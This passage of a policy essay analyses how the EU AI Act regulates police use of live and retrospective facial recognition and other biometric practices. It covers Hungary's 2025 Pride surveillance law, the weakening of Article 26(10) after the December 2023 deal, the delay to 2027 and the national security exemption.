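The main argument for letting police use live facial recognition is speed. A live system can show where a kidnapper is while the child may still be alive, whereas recorded footage can only show where he has been. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi told Hendrix the day after the deal that governments wanted to keep the technology to prevent terrorist attacks and similar crimes (Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*). Police officers already look for wanted faces in crowds, and the exceptions put automated searches under a judge's control. A full ban would rule out these searches even in the few cases where almost everyone would want the police to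 use them.

The main objection is that a system must scan every face to find one person. EDRi also argues that no public evidence shows these systems make people safer. It cites the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, who warned that police routinely invoke terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance.

The Act's limits on time and place partly protect against permanent surveillance, since a judge who takes them seriously would refuse to authorise continuous facial recognition at a station. But the final text added searches for missing persons to the permitted purposes, and in a large country someone is always missing. Police could therefore keep requesting new authorisations, so the protection depends largely on how often judges refuse them.

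Campaigners also argue that any exception makes the practice normal. EDRi warned that exceptions would amount to "a mass surveillance roadmap". To use them, a country has to pass a law, buy software and connect its cameras. Wider use then costs little and may tempt a later government. The legal scholar Douwe Korff made a related criticism in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, calling the result only "an in-principle prohibition" with complex exceptions.

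Defenders of the deal can reply that without the Act, countries could have built the same systems under national law. The Act sets a list of crimes that no government can extend on its own. This seems legally right, but the list only helps if someone enforces it.

### Use since February 2025

The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*. Under the guidelines, a search counts as live unless there is what the Act calls a significant delay, meaning one so long that the person has probably left the scene.

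Some governments have since moved towards using the technology, including Germany's, which Hahn had named in 2022 as the only government on the campaigners' side. In the German state of Hesse, police introduced live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. A paper published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, calls this a "Dammbruch" (the bursting of a dam). In July 2026 the Bundestag's interior committee approved a federal police bill that includes live biometric surveillance and sent it on for a final debate (The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*). The governing parties behind the bill include the Social Democrats, who belong to Benifei's group in the European Parliament.

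Italian politicians argued over facial recognition and the AI Act in the summer of 2026, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). By 1 October, Italy, Benifei's country, had switched on live facial recognition, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

### Hungary's facial recognition law

The biggest dispute so far has been about Hungary. On 18 March 2025 its parliament effectively banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition for all minor infractions, including taking part in a banned march. Participants faced fines of 200,000 forints, about €500.

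Benifei responded within days. "What was announced by Orbán is illegal," he said of the prime minister's plan, arguing that police cannot use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters unless they have links to serious crimes. He called Hungary "the first big test" for the Act and urged the Commission to look into the plan (Zsiros, 2025, *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*). Laura Caroli, who had worked for him on the negotiations, also thought Article 5 forbade the plan, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

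The Commission was more cautious. A spokesperson said that the answer depended on whether police identified people live or afterwards. Joining a banned march is not an Annex II crime, so live identification would be illegal. But if officers filmed the march and identified people days later, Article 5(1)(h) would not apply. Benifei did not address this difference in his statement, though he argued separately that the plan broke the GDPR.

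In *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025), four campaigners argue that the Hungarian police's use of facial recognition counts as live identification. The police send a still image to a forensic institute, whose software compares it with photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences and returns the five closest matches. The police then decide which of them, if any, is the suspect. The campaigners say this is live because officers can now connect to the system directly and identify a protester within moments. They also argue that a fine for a minor infraction is a criminal penalty in EU law, so Hungary can't escape the ban by calling the offence something else.

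Their reading of the guidelines is convincing, but they inferred the direct connection from the text of Hungarian law and had asked the police to confirm it. If the connection works as they describe, Hungarian law violates Article 5.

Budapest's police banned the 2025 Pride march even though the mayor had declared it a municipal event, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In October, seven months after Benifei asked the Commission to act, campaigners were still asking it to protect people at another Pride march, in Pécs (EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025)).

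The campaign group AlgorithmWatch concluded that Europe needs a full ban, because Hungary showed how governments can misuse facial recognition (*Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*). However, Hungary's law went far beyond the Act's exceptions, and a government that ignores a limited ban might ignore a full one too. A full ban would still be easier to enforce, since any live system would be evidence of a breach.

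Hungary has since changed government. On 13 October 2026, its parliament voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from an Orbán-era law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). The 2025 facial recognition powers are in a separate act and cover all minor infractions, even jaywalking, so lifting the restrictions on Pride would not by itself end them.

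## Recorded footage, the other biometric bans and national security

A ban on live facial recognition achieves little if police can search recorded footage instead. If they can run every face filmed at a demonstration through a database a minute later, the ban changes almost nothing. Having to wait until the next morning would keep them from using the system to stop someone in the street, but they could still find out who was there.

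The Council's 2022 position could have allowed the one-minute search. It defined live identification as happening "instantaneously or near instantaneously" and dropped the Commission's wording on short delays, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that sets the institutions' positions side by side. The final Act restored the Commission's definition, so the one-minute search counts as live. The next-morning search depends on the rules for recorded footage.

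### Four versions of the rule

Parliament's mandate allowed biometric searches of recorded footage only with a judge's prior approval, and only if police strictly needed them because of a serious crime that had already happened. It defined "serious" by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists cross-border offences such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime, but not murder. Police could not have searched recorded footage for the suspect in an ordinary murder, which gave governments a good reason to reject this version. The final Act lets police search for such a suspect live.

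On 24 November 2023 the Spanish presidency countered with a much more permissive proposal, which classed identification from recorded footage as high-risk. Police would have had to notify two national authorities that they were using such a system, but they would not have needed approval for a search, and searches would not have been limited to a list of crimes.

The deal of 8 December was closer to Parliament's position. Police could search recorded footage only for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime, according to Parliament's press release. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the next day, reported the same limit but warned that nobody had yet settled what counted as "serious". Benifei said "the effort was worth it", quoted in Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

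The negotiators had not agreed a complete legal text, so officials had to write one. The Council had a full draft by 22 December, and its rule on recorded footage was weaker. The final Article 26(10) applies when police search for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence", which no longer has to be serious. According to the copy on Springlex (2024), a site that republishes EU law, police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. *Article 26.10* on myctrl.tools reproduces this exception in full.

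### What changed after the deal

Suppose a shop camera films a woman stealing a phone, and police compare her face with a database to identify her. Parliament's mandate would have forbidden this, and so would the December deal, unless phone theft counted as a serious crime. Under the final Act, police can do it without authorisation. If they then want to trace her through a month of footage from the city's stations, they need authorisation, but they can start the search and request it within 48 hours.

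Svenja Hahn, a shadow rapporteur during the talks, called the final text an "attack on civil rights". She objected that police could now search recordings without a court's approval and that this was not in the original agreement, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. Table.Media reported in January 2024 that she also blamed the Spanish presidency for a text that departed from the deal on crucial points, which she called "unspeakable". She is right about courts when police are first identifying a suspect, which is probably the search detectives want most often.

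The campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face gave a similar account in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*. It wrote that governments had forced Parliament to give up the limit to serious cross-border crimes, although Spain had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December. It said France had reportedly pushed hardest, ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics. It also complained that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime could now justify a search. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches only if they have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person.

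Carme Artigas announced on the night of the December deal that it contained "no loopholes" in the protection of fundamental rights, according to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. She and Benifei were both praising that deal, so neither was defending the later changes.

The redraft's exemption for a single face from a crime scene may be justified on practical grounds. When detectives have one picture of an unknown thief, a judge has little to check beyond whether a theft took place and whether the picture shows the thief. That doesn't explain why officials removed the word "serious", or why they did so after the politicians had announced a deal.

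Hungary shows how much that word mattered. Under the December deal, police could not have used recordings to identify people whose only offence was joining a banned Pride march. Article 26(10) of the final Act allows searches for any criminal offence, so the campaigners' own argument that the fine for joining such a march is a criminal penalty could help the police. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply.

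Recital 95, in the copy published by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX (2024), is stricter than the article. Under the recital, police should limit each search to certain people, places and times, use a closed set of legally acquired footage, and never use recordings to get round the live ban. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

### The delay to December 2027

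Even this weaker rule does not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include remote biometric identification, and Article 26 is in Section 3, so the delay covers Article 26(10), which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. According to EUR-Lex, the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before that date.

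Police forces and other public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if a system is on the market or in use before the high-risk duties begin, unless its design changes significantly before then. The original Act had the same deadline, but only for systems introduced before August 2026. The new law moves that cut-off to December 2027. Under its recitals, later copies of an existing model also qualify, so a police force that buys an older model in 2028 could probably wait until 2030.

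Lawmakers blamed the late technical standards and countries that had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. These are good reasons to give more time to developers, who need standards to show that a system is accurate enough. They are weaker for Article 26(10), because police don't need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission.

Until the rule applies, searches of recorded footage depend mainly on national law and the EU's data protection directive for police. Countries may also set stricter limits, as the Commission reminded them in February 2024, according to Biometric Update.

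### The four other bans

Parliament also wanted to ban four practices that the Commission's draft had allowed. The presidency accepted one as written and offered narrower versions of the others. An official said negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning after a night of talks, according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation based on more than 100 internal documents.

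| | Parliament's mandate | Presidency's offer, 24 November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting people by sensitive traits** | Ban for all sensitive or protected traits | Ban for political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, unless the trait has a link to a specific crime or threat | Ban on inferring those traits or race from biometric data; no exception for links to crime, but a carve-out for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement (Article 5(1)(g)) |
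| **Scraping faces** | Ban on building databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Same wording | Same ban (Article 5(1)(e)) |
| **Emotion recognition** | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Same as the offer (Article 5(1)(f)) |
| **Predictive policing** | Ban on predicting offences from profiling or personal traits, including location and past crimes, for individuals and groups | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from a system's output, if this infringes rights | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |

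Parliament did best on scraping. The main gap is that the ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, so a tool that collects pictures of one named person falls outside it. The ban applies to tools that build or expand a database, so it may not stop police from searching one that somebody else has already scraped.

Parliament got race onto the list of **sensitive traits** and removed the general exception for traits linked to a crime. But Reclaim Your Face expects police to be able to sort people in camera footage by skin colour, and Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police are free to use these systems. The carve-out can be read that way, or more narrowly, as allowing police to label and filter images they already hold. A court will probably have to settle the question.

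France had wanted police to have more latitude, and told the Council on 24 November 2023 that they must be able to look for a violent extremist by a badge or accessory that shows a religious belief or political opinion. A badge is not biometric data, so the final ban doesn't seem to prevent such a search.

Parliament lost half of its ban on **emotion recognition**. Five days after the presidency's offer, Denmark's ambassador argued that any ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia also resisted extending the bans to police. As a result, police may use software that claims to detect lies, which Reclaim Your Face says has no credible scientific basis. If the campaigners are right about the science, the final rule is hard to defend. A wrong reading can do more harm in a police interview or an asylum case than in a staff meeting,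 and a suspect or asylum seeker is no freer to leave than an employee. Access Now also warned that the safety exception could let schools and employers use "aggression detection" systems that rate Black men as more aggressive than white men.

The word "solely" weakens the ban on **predictive policing**, because the ban does not apply if a prediction also rests on facts linked to a crime. Nor does it cover software that predicts where crimes will happen, as long as the software doesn't assess individuals. EDRi concluded that the ban misses most predictive policing systems. Spain had a direct interest because its own police used such software while it chaired the Council. Its ambassador told colleagues in October 2023 that predictive policing was "an important tool". The following month, Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic argued against a complete ban.

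Where these practices remain legal, most count as high-risk, so the delay also covers the duties that come with them.

### National security

The national security exemption is broader than any of these gaps because it removes a use of AI from the whole Act, including the bans. The Commission had proposed exempting only systems for exclusively military purposes, and Parliament's mandate kept that wording. The Council wanted to exempt defence and national security as well, regardless of which body carried out the work.

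France led the push to exclude security and defence from the Act. At a meeting of ambassadors on 18 November 2022, its representative said the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", according to the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position.

A year later, the presidency told governments that Parliament seemed to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording. It proposed a new version under which the Act would not affect countries' powers over "public security or national security". The new version conceded little, because ordinary police work is largely a matter of public security.

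Only national security remains in the final Article 2(3). The article protects countries' powers in that area and exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act applies again if police use the same software in an ordinary investigation, as Recital 24 confirms. Parliament therefore kept ordinary policing under the Act, but it lost the main argument. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

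The governments had a strong legal argument, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could cite national security to justify using AI to watch climate protests. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told them that the EU's top court interprets the exception narrowly, requires governments to justify it, and still holds private companies to EU law when they help with security work. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect, because national constitutions still protect people's rights.

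These limits help only if someone can challenge the surveillance. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that oversight usually begins after a violation and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Secrecy makes complaining harder in national security cases, since people rarely learn that a camera system has identified them.
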